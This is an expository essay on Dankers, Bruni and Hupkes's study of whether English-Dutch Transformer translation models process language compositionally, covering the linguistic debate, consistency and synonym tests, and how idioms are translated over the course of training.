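# Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes on the compositionality of natural language in machine translation

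## In what sense is natural language compositional?

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Linguists use it to explain why someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat" without having encountered the phrase before. Linguists and philosophers have long disputed whether human languages obey the principle. Since the 1980s, researchers have also disputed whether artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can handle language in this way.

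In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (2021), Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes argued that researchers had been testing networks for the kind of compositionality found in arithmetic, and that real languages also need a looser kind. Verna Dankers was then at the University of Edinburgh, Elia Bruni at the University of Osnabrück and Dieuwke Hupkes at Facebook AI Research. They trained networks to translate English into Dutch and examined which kind of compositionality the translations followed.

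### The strict reading and the loose one

In the linguist Barbara Partee's wording of 1984, what a compound expression means is "a function of the meanings of its parts" and of how the syntax combines them. "Function" has its mathematical sense here: the same inputs always give the same output. If μ assigns meanings to expressions, then for the rule that joins a verb to its object there is some operation r such that

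μ(kick the dog) = r(μ(kick), μ(the dog)).

It follows that swapping a part for a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole as it was.

Partee's wording puts hardly any limit on the function. It may depend on the structure of the entire sentence, and the meanings of the parts may depend on words elsewhere. Linguists call this weak, open or global compositionality. Under local compositionality (also "strong" or "closed"), a phrase's meaning depends only on its own parts. Arithmetic is compositional in this local sense, since (3+5) is 8 in any sum that contains it.

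Some ordinary English sentences are hard to explain on the local reading. In "these dates are perfect for our dish", the dates are fruit, but if "wedding" replaces "dish", they are days on a calendar. The phrase "these dates" is the same in both sentences. Dutch has separate words for the two meanings, *dadels* and *data*, so a translator who worked strictly phrase by phrase would have to guess. Idioms raise a different problem. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", which nobody could work out from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". In "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement", the words are literal, but the reader learns this only from what follows. "Every human likes a cat" contains no odd words, but it can mean either that everybody likes one particular cat or that each person likes some cat or other, which linguists call a scope ambiguity.

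Some harder cases involve no ambiguity. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) borrow one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose X and Y are two tautologies, so both are true in all circumstances. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of circumstances in which it is true, X and Y are synonymous, and on the local reading "Peter thinks that X" must mean the same as "Peter thinks that Y". But Peter may have noticed that one is true and not the other. The global reading avoids this problem because it allows the meaning of the larger sentence to depend on the structures of X and Y, which differ.

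The paradox can now be set out in steps.

1. People understand sentences they have never met. The natural explanation is that they reuse familiar parts, and reuse works best if a part brings the same meaning wherever it goes. This is the local reading.
2. Homonyms, idioms and scope ambiguities are frequent, and nobody can resolve them locally. On the local reading, then, natural language is hardly compositional.
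3. The global reading lets the rest of the sentence fix what the parts mean, so all these cases fit.
4. But someone who needs the whole sentence in order to know what each part means gains little from knowing the parts. The explanation in step 1 has gone.

"Paradox" is a slightly strong word for this tension between two things people want from one principle, since no contradiction follows. Dankers and colleagues deny that local compositionality covers natural language, but they do not deny compositionality in Partee's sense. They want models that interpret locally where a sentence allows it and depart from that where it does not.

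Step 1 is less secure than it looks. In *Compositionality II*, Pagin and Westerståhl found that most of the standard arguments for compositionality prove something weaker. That people can learn a language with infinitely many sentences shows, at most, that some procedure computes the meanings, and that procedure need not be compositional. They argue instead from speed. Hearers interpret speech roughly as it arrives, so the work per sentence has to be small, and simple forms of compositional semantics keep it small. This is a reason to want something like local interpretation, but it doesn't prove that languages have it.

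### Fitting idioms into a compositional semantics

Philosophers of language have a reply to step 2, which they have worked out most fully for idioms. Westerståhl (1999), in *On the Compositionality of Idioms*, first objects that the question of compositionality applies only to a semantics, meaning an assignment of meanings to the expressions of a language, and not to a single phrase. The operation r does not yield "die" when applied to the meanings of "kick" and "the bucket", but compositionality requires only that some operation does.

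The same input must not have two outputs, however, so the idiom and the literal phrase have to be different objects before meanings come in. Westerståhl therefore attaches meanings to derivations, which record the words and rules that built a string, and not to the strings themselves. Given a language with a compositional semantics, he shows several ways to add an idiom:

- Treat the whole idiom as one new word that happens to look like a phrase.
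- Keep the phrase's structure but duplicate the rule that joins verb and object. The duplicate arranges words exactly as the old rule does. Its meaning operation returns "die" for "kick" and "the bucket", and otherwise agrees with r.
- Add a second "pull" and a second "strings" with idiomatic meanings, and let r combine them as usual. This suits "pull strings", because "strings were pulled to secure Henry his position" keeps the idiomatic sense, while "the bucket was kicked by John" is only about a bucket.

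Each structured version allows readings that it should not. If "pail" is a synonym of "bucket", the duplicated rule makes "John kicked the pail" mean that John died. The idiomatic "strings" can appear in "Mary tried to tie several strings", where it has no sensible meaning. A grammar needs further restrictions to exclude these readings, but Westerståhl proves that under mild conditions the restricted semantics is still compositional, and he concludes that idioms pose no particular problem for the principle.

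Pagin and Westerståhl treat ambiguity similarly, giving a homonym two dictionary entries and a sentence such as "every critic reviewed four films" two derivations, one for each reading. The use of two derivations is contested, because some linguists see only one structure in such sentences. The philosopher Jeffry Pelletier concluded from this that compositionality either fails there or does not apply. Letting the sentence mean the set of its readings might save the principle, but Westerståhl warns in *Remarks on scope ambiguity* that this is not guaranteed.

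The operations in Westerståhl's constructions use only the meanings of a phrase's immediate parts, so for idioms the repaired semantics is compositional even in the strict sense. Step 2 of the paradox loses much of its force when a language is described as a set of derivations. But text arrives as strings, so a reader still has to decide whether "date" means the fruit or the calendar day, using evidence outside the phrase, such as "dish" or "wedding". The reply moves the dependence on context from composition to the choice of a derivation, which a translation network also has to make. Dankers and colleagues describe the formal work similarly, with global information settling the problem cases and the rest staying local. They also cite Pagin and Westerståhl on the difficulty of idioms and ambiguities, but don't mention that the two philosophers doubt whether idioms are a problem for compositionality.

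Petersen (2025), in *Degrees of Compositionality (In the Realm of Idioms)*, proposes that parts and structure determine the meaning of the whole to varying degrees, rather than treating compositionality as all-or-nothing.

### Is the unrestricted principle empty?

The complaint in step 4, that the global reading explains little, has a mathematical counterpart. In *From compositional to systematic semantics*, Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any semantics can be encoded as a compositional one, and inferred that the standard definition is formally vacuous. A simple construction illustrates the idea. Take any assignment μ and replace the meaning of each expression t with the pair ⟨μ(t), t⟩, which keeps the old meaning and adds the expression itself. No two expressions now share a meaning, so there are no synonyms to swap and nothing can violate the principle. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*,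 Zadrozny points out an odd consequence of his theorem, that one could assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet so that the ordinary meaning of every sentence is a function of the letters' meanings.

According to Kracht (2009), Westerståhl (1998) objected in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* that Zadrozny changes the underlying semantics. In the construction with pairs, "bucket" and "pail" stop being synonyms, though a semantics of English should capture their synonymy. Pagin and Westerståhl add that a new semantics is of interest only if it agrees with the old one in some suitable sense, and that they know of no theorem that guarantees this. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, replied with a different argument, that a theory can connect the meanings of wholes and parts systematically without being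 compositional. They concluded that semanticists have less reason to keep the principle than they suppose.

Westerståhl seems right about the proof. But Szabo (2008) distinguishes it from an older result by Theo Janssen, who showed that practically any assignment of meanings can be made compositional, without changing the meanings, if one may replace the syntactic rules. According to Kracht, Janssen's result has gone largely unchallenged. It is enough for step 4, because if one can always satisfy the principle by choosing a suitable grammar, then satisfying it shows very little about a language or a network. Zadrozny's remedy was to restrict which functions may compose meanings, and some grammars fail under such a restriction. A test of a network needs restrictions of this sort, stated in advance.

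### Tests on artificial languages

Researchers mostly imposed their restrictions by inventing small languages in which the local reading is true by design. The best known is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. In SCAN, the network has to turn navigation commands into the matching sequences of actions. Baroni (2019) explains in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that "x twice" maps to the action for x performed two times and "x and y" to one action after the other, so "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN.

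Lake and Baroni tested networks on commands withheld from training, and the results depended on which commands were withheld. When they withheld a random fifth, the networks got nearly all of them right. When the training data contained "jump" only on its own, alongside commands such as "run twice" and "walk and look", the networks did very badly on "jump twice". In the networks' defence, a learner who has only ever met "jump" alone might reasonably conclude that it does not combine with other words. In a follow-up, Loula and colleagues addressed this by withholding only combinations of familiar words, such as "around" with "right". They found more evidence of systematic generalisation than before but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

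Hupkes and colleagues thought researchers disagreed about results because they had never agreed on what they were testing. They split compositionality into five properties and wrote a test for each. The tests use a language made up of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. "Echo remove_first D K , E F" gives E F F, because "remove_first" deletes the first string and "echo" repeats the last letter of what remains. They trained three kinds of network on about 85,000 such examples: a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item; a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring items; and a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

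| Test | Question | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Is the output right on new examples? | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Can the network apply pairs of functions it never saw together? | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Can it handle nine or more functions after training on at most eight? | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity | Does the output stay the same when a synonym replaces a function name? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
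| Substitutivity, rare synonym | The same, when the synonym appeared only in a few very short examples | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | Does working step by step give the same output as working all at once? | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | At its peak, on what share of planted exceptions does the network follow the general rule? | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The substitutivity and localism rows give consistency scores, the share of paired outputs that match, whether or not they are correct. To test overgeneralisation, the experimenters gave a few pairs of functions an irregular meaning and watched the network learn. A high overgeneralisation score is a sign that the network had learned the rule, much as a child who says "goed" has learned the rule for the English past tense. The Transformer and the convolutional network later learned most of the exceptions, unless they were too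 rare.

The localism result bears most on the paradox. The experimenters made each network compute the innermost piece of an instruction, replace that piece with the answer, and continue outwards. In a purely local language this should not change the final answer, yet the Transformer, which was right 92% of the time overall, reached its original answer in only 54% of cases. Part of the gap arose because the step-by-step method often produced strings of more than five letters, and in training no function had ever applied directly to strings that long. But a network that had learned what "reverse" means in general could also reverse six letters. The Transformer had therefore achieved high accuracy on a perfectly compositional language without processing it in a fully compositional way.

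Hupkes and colleagues chose an artificial language because they reasoned that, with real text, a failure might only mean that the data didn't require the network to be compositional, and a success might come from memory and rules of thumb. The drawback is that the language contains nothing like "dates" or "kick the bucket". In *Compositionality and Transformers*, a commentary on the study, Strohmaier adds that it has no variables, quantifiers or negation, so the good scores may not carry over to natural language.

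### Why translation

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, who had all helped devise the five tests, then turned to real text. They needed a task in which a network reads ordinary sentences and produces output that reveals how it interpreted them, and neural machine translation is such a task. The network trains on sentences paired with their translations. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder produces the translation word by word, drawing at each step on the most relevant parts of the source.

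The set-up closely resembles SCAN, where the action sequence is the meaning of the command. Here the Dutch sentence stands in for the meaning of the English one, so the principle of compositionality applies with "translation" in place of "meaning". Local compositionality then makes testable predictions. The translation of "the girl" should not depend on the verb phrase that follows it. When two sentences are joined by "and", changing the first should not change the translation of the second. That prediction is clearly undesirable for "she hated bananas and she liked dates", because the translator can tell from "bananas" that the dates are fruit.

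Translations are harder to score than SCAN outputs because a sentence has many good translations, while a SCAN command has exactly one right answer. Dankers and colleagues therefore could not simply count correct outputs. Translation researchers usually report BLEU, which scores translations by their word overlap with a human reference translation. BLEU is averaged over a whole test set, so it cannot show whether a network translated "the girl" the same way from one sentence to the next. Dankers and colleagues instead measured whether a network's translations agree with each other, and rebuilt three of the five tests on that basis. The systematicity and substitutivity tests check for local processing. The overgeneralisation test uses idioms, which local processing translates incorrectly.

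## Does a phrase keep its translation when unrelated words change?

Dankers and colleagues tested whether translation networks change their translation of the second half of a sentence when only the first half is edited. A translator who works strictly phrase by phrase would have no reason to do so.

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes trained Transformers with about 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was an ordinary size for a translation model in 2021 but is tiny now. The training text came from OPUS, a public collection of translated documents. They trained the full models on all 69 million English-Dutch sentence pairs, the medium models on an eighth of them (about 8.6 million) and the small models on a sixty-fourth (about 1.1 million). For each amount of data, they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results.

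Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes first tried to measure general quality on two common test sets, but nearly all of that material was in the training data. They switched to FLORES-101, a newer set of professionally translated sentences from Wikinews and similar sites. On FLORES-101, the small models scored 20.6 BLEU, the medium models 24.4 and the full models 25.8.

For the compositionality tests they used three kinds of sentences:

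- Synthetic sentences come from ten templates filled from word lists, such as "The poet criticises the king". They average nine words, against sixteen in OPUS.
- Semi-natural sentences put real phrases from OPUS into simple frames, so that a friend reads an article about "the development of ascites in rats with liver cirrhosis".
- Natural sentences come straight from OPUS.

### What counts as consistent

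Lake and Baroni withheld chosen combinations from the SCAN training data, but this is hard to do with 69 million sentence pairs. Dankers and colleagues reasoned that a systematic network must at least interpret an expression the same way in different contexts. Their consistency score is the share of translation pairs that match, apart from expected changes.

In their first systematicity test, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes swapped one noun in a sentence, either in the subject or in the verb phrase. If "baker" replaces "poet" in "The poet criticises the king", the Dutch translation should differ in one word. They also allowed the article to change, because Dutch has two words for "the", *de* and *het*, and the noun determines which is right.

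In the second test they joined two sentences with "and" and looked only at the translation of the second. They either swapped a noun in the first sentence or replaced the first sentence altogether. Here is one of their pairs, where "father" takes the place of "king":

- English: "The aunts criticise the king, and the man definitely observes the mayor."
- Dutch second half, with "king": *en de man neemt zeker de burgemeester in de gaten*
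- Dutch second half, with "father": *en de man neemt de burgemeester zeker in de gaten*

*Zeker* ("definitely") has moved from before the words for "the mayor" to after them. The pair counts as inconsistent, even though both orders are acceptable Dutch and mean the same thing. Both versions also contain the same mistake, since the Dutch expression for keeping an eye on someone uses the verb *houdt* ("keeps"), not *neemt* ("takes"). A consistency score can't detect a mistake that both translations share. Whether high or low, the score is therefore not a reliable measure of translation quality.

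### The scores

| Change to the English | Test data | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a noun in the subject | synthetic | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Swap a noun in the subject | semi-natural | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Swap a noun in the verb phrase | synthetic | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Swap a noun in the first of two sentences | synthetic | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Swap a noun in the first of two sentences | semi-natural | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
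| Swap a noun in the first of two sentences | natural | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Replace the first of two sentences | synthetic | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replace the first of two sentences | semi-natural | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Replace the first of two sentences | natural | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

A strictly local translator would score 1 in every row. With natural text, even the full models changed a sentence's translation more often than not when the sentence before it was replaced. They scored 0.47 after a complete replacement, compared with 0.72 after a noun swap, although the sentence being compared was the same in both cases.

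Comparisons between kinds of test data are harder to interpret, because the two translations must match exactly and a longer sentence has more places to differ. Suppose every word independently has a 99% chance of staying the same. A nine-word sentence then stays unchanged with probability 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91, close to the full models' 0.92 on synthetic data after a noun swap in the first sentence. The probability falls to 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85 for sixteen words and 0.82 for twenty, the length of some semi-natural sentences. The full models scored 0.76 on semi-natural and 0.72 on natural data. On these assumptions, length explains much of the drop but not all.

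A graded measure would avoid some of this trouble. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, used one on translation between German and English. They made small edits, such as deleting an adverb or raising a number slightly, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the two translations. By their threshold, 13% of the Transformer's translations changed in a major way. Human judges found that the edit altered the quality of the translation in 19% of cases. In one example, the source sentence described an accident involving a coach carrying 43 senior citizens. When the number was changed to 45, the translation described an accident involving "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

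### Doughnuts and donuts

On the local reading of compositionality, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the translation of the sentence. Dankers and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of British and American terms. Some pairs differ only in spelling ("doughnut" and "donut"), and others are different words ("aubergine" and "eggplant"). They swapped the terms in natural sentences and in templates, such as "the king that eats the doughnut". They scored the translation of the whole sentence and, separately, the translation of the synonym alone.

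| Test data | What must match | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | whole sentence | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic | synonym only | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Semi-natural | whole sentence | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Semi-natural | synonym only | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Natural | whole sentence | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Natural | synonym only | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On natural sentences, the full models translated the two synonyms alike in 85% of pairs but the whole sentence alike in only 63%. So in about 22% of pairs, the models translated the synonyms alike but changed something else in the sentence.

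Scores varied widely between synonym pairs. On natural sentences, the whole-sentence score was 0.09 for "flautist" and "flutist" and 0.75 for "moustache" and "mustache". Dankers and colleagues point to frequency, since "flautist" and "flutist" each occur only about a hundred times in the corpus. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "aluminium" is far more common than "moustache" but scored 0.52. A few pairs are also imperfect synonyms. "Football" in an American text usually means a different sport from "soccer", so a translator might have good reason to translate them differently.

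Other failures cannot be excused in this way. The networks occasionally translated "donut" as *ezel*, which means donkey. They sometimes translated "eggplant" too locally, as a compound of the Dutch words for "egg" and "plant". Except for "flautist" and "ladybug" in the small models, the networks translated every synonym correctly in at least one sentence, so they had learned nearly all the words but did not always translate them correctly.

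### Mistakes or paraphrases?

Two translations can differ and both be good, so Dankers and colleagues examined a sample of the inconsistent pairs by hand. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 900 pairs, but the appendix describes 900 for each of the two tests, and Dankers later gave the total as 1,800.

For systematicity, 40% of the inconsistencies were errors, where one translation had a mistake that the other lacked. Some involved a single word, as when "poets" was translated once correctly as *dichters* and once as *de potten* ("the pots"). In others, the verb agreed with the wrong noun. Another 38% of the inconsistencies were rephrasings, such as the change in the position of *zeker*, and 6% were formatting differences, mostly in commas.

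The remaining 16% were unplanned ambiguities in the English. "Director" can mean a company director (*directeur*) or a film director (*regisseur*), and some networks switched between them after an edit elsewhere. Some templates also had two readings. In a sentence that begins "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims", what the victims do may be part of the wish or a separate fact. Dutch word order differs between the two readings, so a change of reading changes the translation. But the networks sometimes used the subordinate word order where that reading was impossible, so they may have been reacting to particular words rather than reinterpreting the sentence.

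In the synonym test, only 24% of the inconsistencies involved the synonyms themselves, most often because the network had left one of them in English. The rest looked just like those in the systematicity test.

It is not always clear whether a changed translation is a rephrasing or an error. Dankers and colleagues give the example of "the single largest" business, which became *de grootste* ("the largest") in one translation and *de enige grootste* ("the only largest") in another.

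The inconsistencies would be an argument for global processing if the networks had been using the context sensibly. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as more formal Dutch in response to a British spelling, but found no such pattern. They could not trace the reorderings to the edits either. A plausible explanation is that the decoder picks the highest-scoring wording, and when two wordings score almost equally, any change to the input can change which one it picks. That would be global processing only in the sense that any part of the sentence can affect the translation of any other part, and it would not help a network decide whether "dates" means days or fruit.

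### Does more data make a network more compositional?

Scores mostly rise with training data, and Dankers and colleagues conclude that networks trained on more data are more compositional. They call this unfavourable, because compositionality is supposed to explain how people generalise from few examples, and a network that needs tens of millions of sentences to become consistent is not doing that.

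Consistency did not always improve with more training data. On semi-natural sentences with a swapped subject noun, the small, medium and full models scored 0.63, 0.66 and 0.64, so 64 times as much data made almost no difference. With the first sentence replaced, the semi-natural score was 0.49 for both the medium and full models. Averaged over all nine rows of the systematicity table, consistency rose from 0.58 for the small models to 0.70 for the medium ones, but only to 0.73 for the full ones. The natural sentences came from OPUS, so the full models had presumably been trained on all of them and the small models on only about one in 64. Some of the advantage on natural data may therefore be due to familiarity.

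The manual analysis suggests a different reading of the rise. Errors made up 59% of the systematicity inconsistencies for the small models, 34% for the medium and 27% for the full. These are shares of the inconsistencies, which were themselves becoming rarer. The sample came from the tests with joined sentences, where on average the small models were inconsistent in 48% of pairs, the medium models in 34% and the full models in 30%. Multiplying gives a rough estimate of how often each kind of inconsistency occurred:

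| Share of all sentence pairs (rough estimate) | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, with an error in one translation | 28% | 12% | 8% |
| Inconsistent for another reason | 20% | 23% | 22% |

The estimate is crude, because a pair could contain several changes and the published percentages are averages over subsets. But it indicates fairly clearly that nearly all of the gain in consistency came from fewer errors, while rephrasings and the other changes stayed at about a fifth of all pairs. More data seems to have improved these networks' translations without making them any more likely to keep the same wording, so calling them "more compositional" overstates the change.

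### Training for consistency

Researchers have since raised the scores without adding data. Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Regularization Training for Compositional Generalization*, added two penalties to the usual training objective:

L = L_ce + αL_r + βL_p

L_ce is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong next word. L_r is low when the lists of numbers that represent a word inside the network are similar across sentences and differ from those of other words. For L_p, the network processes each sentence twice with different parts randomly switched off, and L_p grows with the difference between the two sets of predictions. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts, and for Dutch they were 0.2 and 1.

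On the systematicity tests, average consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for small models and from 0.70 to 0.76 for medium ones, above the original full models' 0.73. BLEU rose by 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively. The gain for medium models is less certain than it looks, because Yin and colleagues appear to have reused the published baseline scores, which match theirs in all nine rows. When they retrained the small baseline, it averaged 0.62 instead of the original 0.58, so differences in set-up alone can shift the score by 0.04.

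*Joint Dropout* (Araabi, Niculae and Monz, 2023) replaces matching phrases in both languages of the training data with variables, and adds the resulting sentences to the originals. For example, the German-English pair *Sie hat Rom besucht* and "She visited Rome" becomes "X₁ hat X₂ besucht" and "Y₁ visited Y₂". The network has to translate the rest of the sentence without knowing which phrases the variables replaced, which is close to pure local compositionality.

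In English-Dutch models trained on 5,000 to 200,000 sentence pairs, consistency after a noun swap improved at every training-set size. With 200,000 pairs it rose from 58.2% to 65.4%, but BLEU fell from 19.2 to 18.7. A network can therefore become more consistent without translating better. Araabi and colleagues aimed only at local compositionality, and they acknowledge that idioms need a more global approach.

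### Language models

People now often translate with large language models, which usually choose each word partly at random and so may translate the same sentence differently on two attempts. A fair version of the test would first measure how often this happens when nothing in the sentence has changed. Dankers wrote in 2025 that inconsistencies in these models might be unavoidable and harmless, a sign of a humanlike ability to paraphrase, as long as they introduce no errors. On this view, the importance of consistency depends on the application, and is greater when the training data represent the intended use poorly. The manual analysis supports this, since the small models' inconsistencies were the most likely to be mistakes.

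The evidence on language models is mostly indirect. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that language models and recent multilingual translation models handle spelling errors, abbreviations and similar noise far better than earlier models. That is encouraging, but misspelling a word is a different kind of change from using a new noun. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three older language models, including GPT-4, on a range of language tasks. The tests check whether outputs stay the same, or change as they should, when the input changes in a known way. The average failure rate was 18%, though false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous.

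Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, come closer to testing whether a phrase keeps its translation. As a baseline for a study of dictionary entries in prompts, they had nine language models, including GPT-5.5, translate sentences containing 150 Mandarin nouns into English. The models gave a noun its usual translation 86% of the time when it suited the sentence, but 71% when it did not, as with a programmer in a sentence about ripeness. The rate fell for every model, so the translation of a noun still depends on the words around it. But those words made the sentences implausible and were not merely unrelated to the noun, so there was some reason to depart from the usual translation.

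In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine translations of scientific texts from English into French, and found that the humans varied their wording of technical terms more than the machines did. Standard consistency measures penalize that variation. When Dahan and colleagues made the systems follow a glossary, the systems translated the terms more accurately and consistently, but carried over less of the variation in the English, such as an author's switch from a full term to a shorter form.

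## When do translation models translate idioms word for word?

A network can mistranslate an idiom by working too locally, translating each phrase separately. It would then turn "it's raining cats and dogs" into *het regent katten en honden*, which has only a literal meaning in Dutch. Dankers and colleagues therefore used idioms to test for overgeneralisation, which means applying a general rule to an exception.

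Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes chose 20 idioms from MAGPIE, a large collection of English idioms in context. Each idiom occurred at least 200 times in OPUS, where over 80% of its Dutch translations were not literal. The frequency requirement favoured everyday phrases such as "by heart", "take stock" and "in the short run", and "kick the bucket" is not on the list. For the synthetic and semi-natural data, they put each idiom into a fixed clause attached to a person, such as "the king that said 'I knew the formula by heart'".

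For each idiom, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes picked a keyword whose literal translation would show that the model had translated the idiom word for word. The Dutch for "by heart" is *uit het hoofd* ("from the head"), so a translation that contains *hart* ("heart") counts as overgeneralised. This makes thousands of translations easy to score, but it misses wrong translations that don't contain the keyword's literal translation. For example, a model that leaves the idiom out scores as well as one that translates it perfectly.

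### Literal first, idiomatic later

Dankers and colleagues ran the test at ten points during training. Whatever the amount of training data, the networks went through the same phases.

1. At first the networks produce only very frequent Dutch words. After one pass through their training data, the small and medium models write little more than strings of *de* ("the"). Somewhat later they write simple sentences that have little to do with the English. One medium model translated "Once in a while, a student surprises you" as *Als je een student bent* ("If you are a student"). Overgeneralisation is low in this phase only because the keywords are missing.
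2. Literal translation then peaks. After two passes, a full model turned "in the short run" into *in de korte loop*, using a word for walking.
3. Finally, idiomatic translations replace the literal ones. The networks must have memorised these from examples, since nothing in "by" and "heart" leads to *uit het hoofd*.

The height of the peak varied greatly between idioms. These are some of the highest shares of literal translations that the networks reached on natural sentences:

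| Idiom | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| state of the art | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| out of the blue | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| by heart | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| keep tabs on | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| follow suit | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| in the short run | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| come to terms with | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 20 idioms | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A network with a low peak can still mistranslate idioms. In one test, a network translated "come to terms with" as *komen overeen met* ("correspond to"), which is wrong but contains no literal translation of "terms".

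On average, the rate of literal translation peaked at almost the same level for all three amounts of data, but it then fell further in the models trained on more data. Dankers reported in 2025 that near the end of training, the small models still translated more than 50% of the natural examples literally, the medium models more than 25% and the full models more than 5%. Familiarity with the test sentences may again have made the full models look better than they were.

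The small models were trained on much less data. An idiom that occurs 200 times in the full corpus would occur about 25 times in the medium one and three times in the small one. Training made about 160 passes through the small corpus and about 30 through the full one. A small model would have processed the idiom some 500 times, always in the same three sentences, and a full model 6,000 times in 200 different sentences. Dankers leaves open whether the number of examples or their variety matters more, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

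### Does the context help?

Dankers and colleagues also placed each idiom among ten random words. The network then translated 18 of the 20 idioms literally. "Follow suit" became *volgen pak*, where *pak* means a suit of clothes. "Out of the blue" became *uit het blauwe*, although the trained networks rarely made this mistake in proper sentences. The researchers concluded that the networks do not simply store an idiom as a single unit, and that they translate it idiomatically only in certain contexts.

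That would be desirable if the networks used the context to work out what the idiom means, but there is little evidence that they did. In 2025 Dankers compared natural sentences with semi-natural ones, in which the idiom always appears in the same quoted clause. By the end of training, natural context had lowered the share of literal translations by at least ten percentage points for only six idioms in the full models, ten in the medium and eight in the small. Dankers suggests that the networks may be poor at telling figurative from literal uses. But the full models may have translated some idioms correctly in both kinds of sentence, which would leave nothing for context to improve. The results with random words are also hard to interpret, because random words lack grammar as well as meaning, and the networks may have been reacting to text that was not a sentence.

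The test does not measure whether a network can recognise when an idiom's words are used literally. Dankers gives the example of a teacher who judges "the state of the art her students had created" in a pottery workshop. A network that always chose the idiomatic translation would get this sentence wrong and still have a perfect score on the 20 idioms.

### Idioms come late in training

Because some intermediate versions of the original models were no longer available, Dankers later retrained one model of each size and tracked several measures together. In the full model, literal translations of idioms were still falling rapidly between the sixth and the twentieth pass through the data, while BLEU changed much less. Idioms make up a small part of ordinary text, so they have little effect on a general quality score. Developers who stop training when BLEU levels off, as Dankers and colleagues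 did, may therefore stop before a model has learned to translate idioms.

The full model's systematicity, measured by whether the second of two joined sentences keeps its translation, peaked at about the sixth pass, then declined slightly while idiom translation kept improving. Dankers suggests that the abilities needed to translate idioms, or to reorder words extensively, may conflict with translating each sentence independently. Such a conflict would directly show the tension between local and global processing, but a slight decline in a single model is weak evidence for it.

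### How the networks process idioms

In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied a much wider range of idioms. They gave about 37,000 MAGPIE sentences containing 1,482 idioms to existing Transformers that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. Some sentences used the phrase figuratively and others literally.

The models translated 76% to 82% of figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, and 91% to 95% of literal uses, again judged by keywords. Speakers of the seven languages checked samples of the keyword-based labels. For figurative uses, they agreed with 74% to 97% of the "word for word" labels and 75% to 88% of the labels for other translations.

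A word-for-word translation is not always a mistake, because some idioms have a close counterpart in the other language. When Dankers applied the same labels to existing Dutch translations in OPUS, 46% contained a literal keyword, compared with about 70% of the Dutch model's translations, though some of the English phrases were probably literal in the first place. The model was clearly too literal, but by less than the 70% figure alone suggests. The more often OPUS contained a non-literal translation of an idiom, the more often the models produced one, with a rank correlation of 0.44.

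The researchers then looked at what happens inside the models when an idiomatic translation succeeds. A Transformer represents each word partly by drawing on other words, and its attention weights record how much it draws on each one. Dankers, Lucas and Titov compared idioms that the models had translated non-literally with literal uses that they had translated word for word. They found two differences, which held for all seven languages:

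- In the encoder, the words of an idiom gave more weight to each other and less to the rest of the sentence.
- In the decoder, the word being produced gave less weight to the idiom's noun and more to the marker that ends the English sentence. Other research suggests that attention to such markers contributes little, so the decoder was probably drawing less on the English text.

In their interpretation, the encoder groups the idiom into something like a single unit, and the decoder produces the memorised translation more or less independently. This resembles Westerståhl's proposal to treat an idiom as one new word. It is odd that the idiom's words drew less on the surrounding sentence, since that context distinguishes figurative from literal uses. This may be partly because some phrases are nearly always figurative. A simple classifier could predict figurative use better than chance from the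 idiom's words alone, before the model had combined them with any context.

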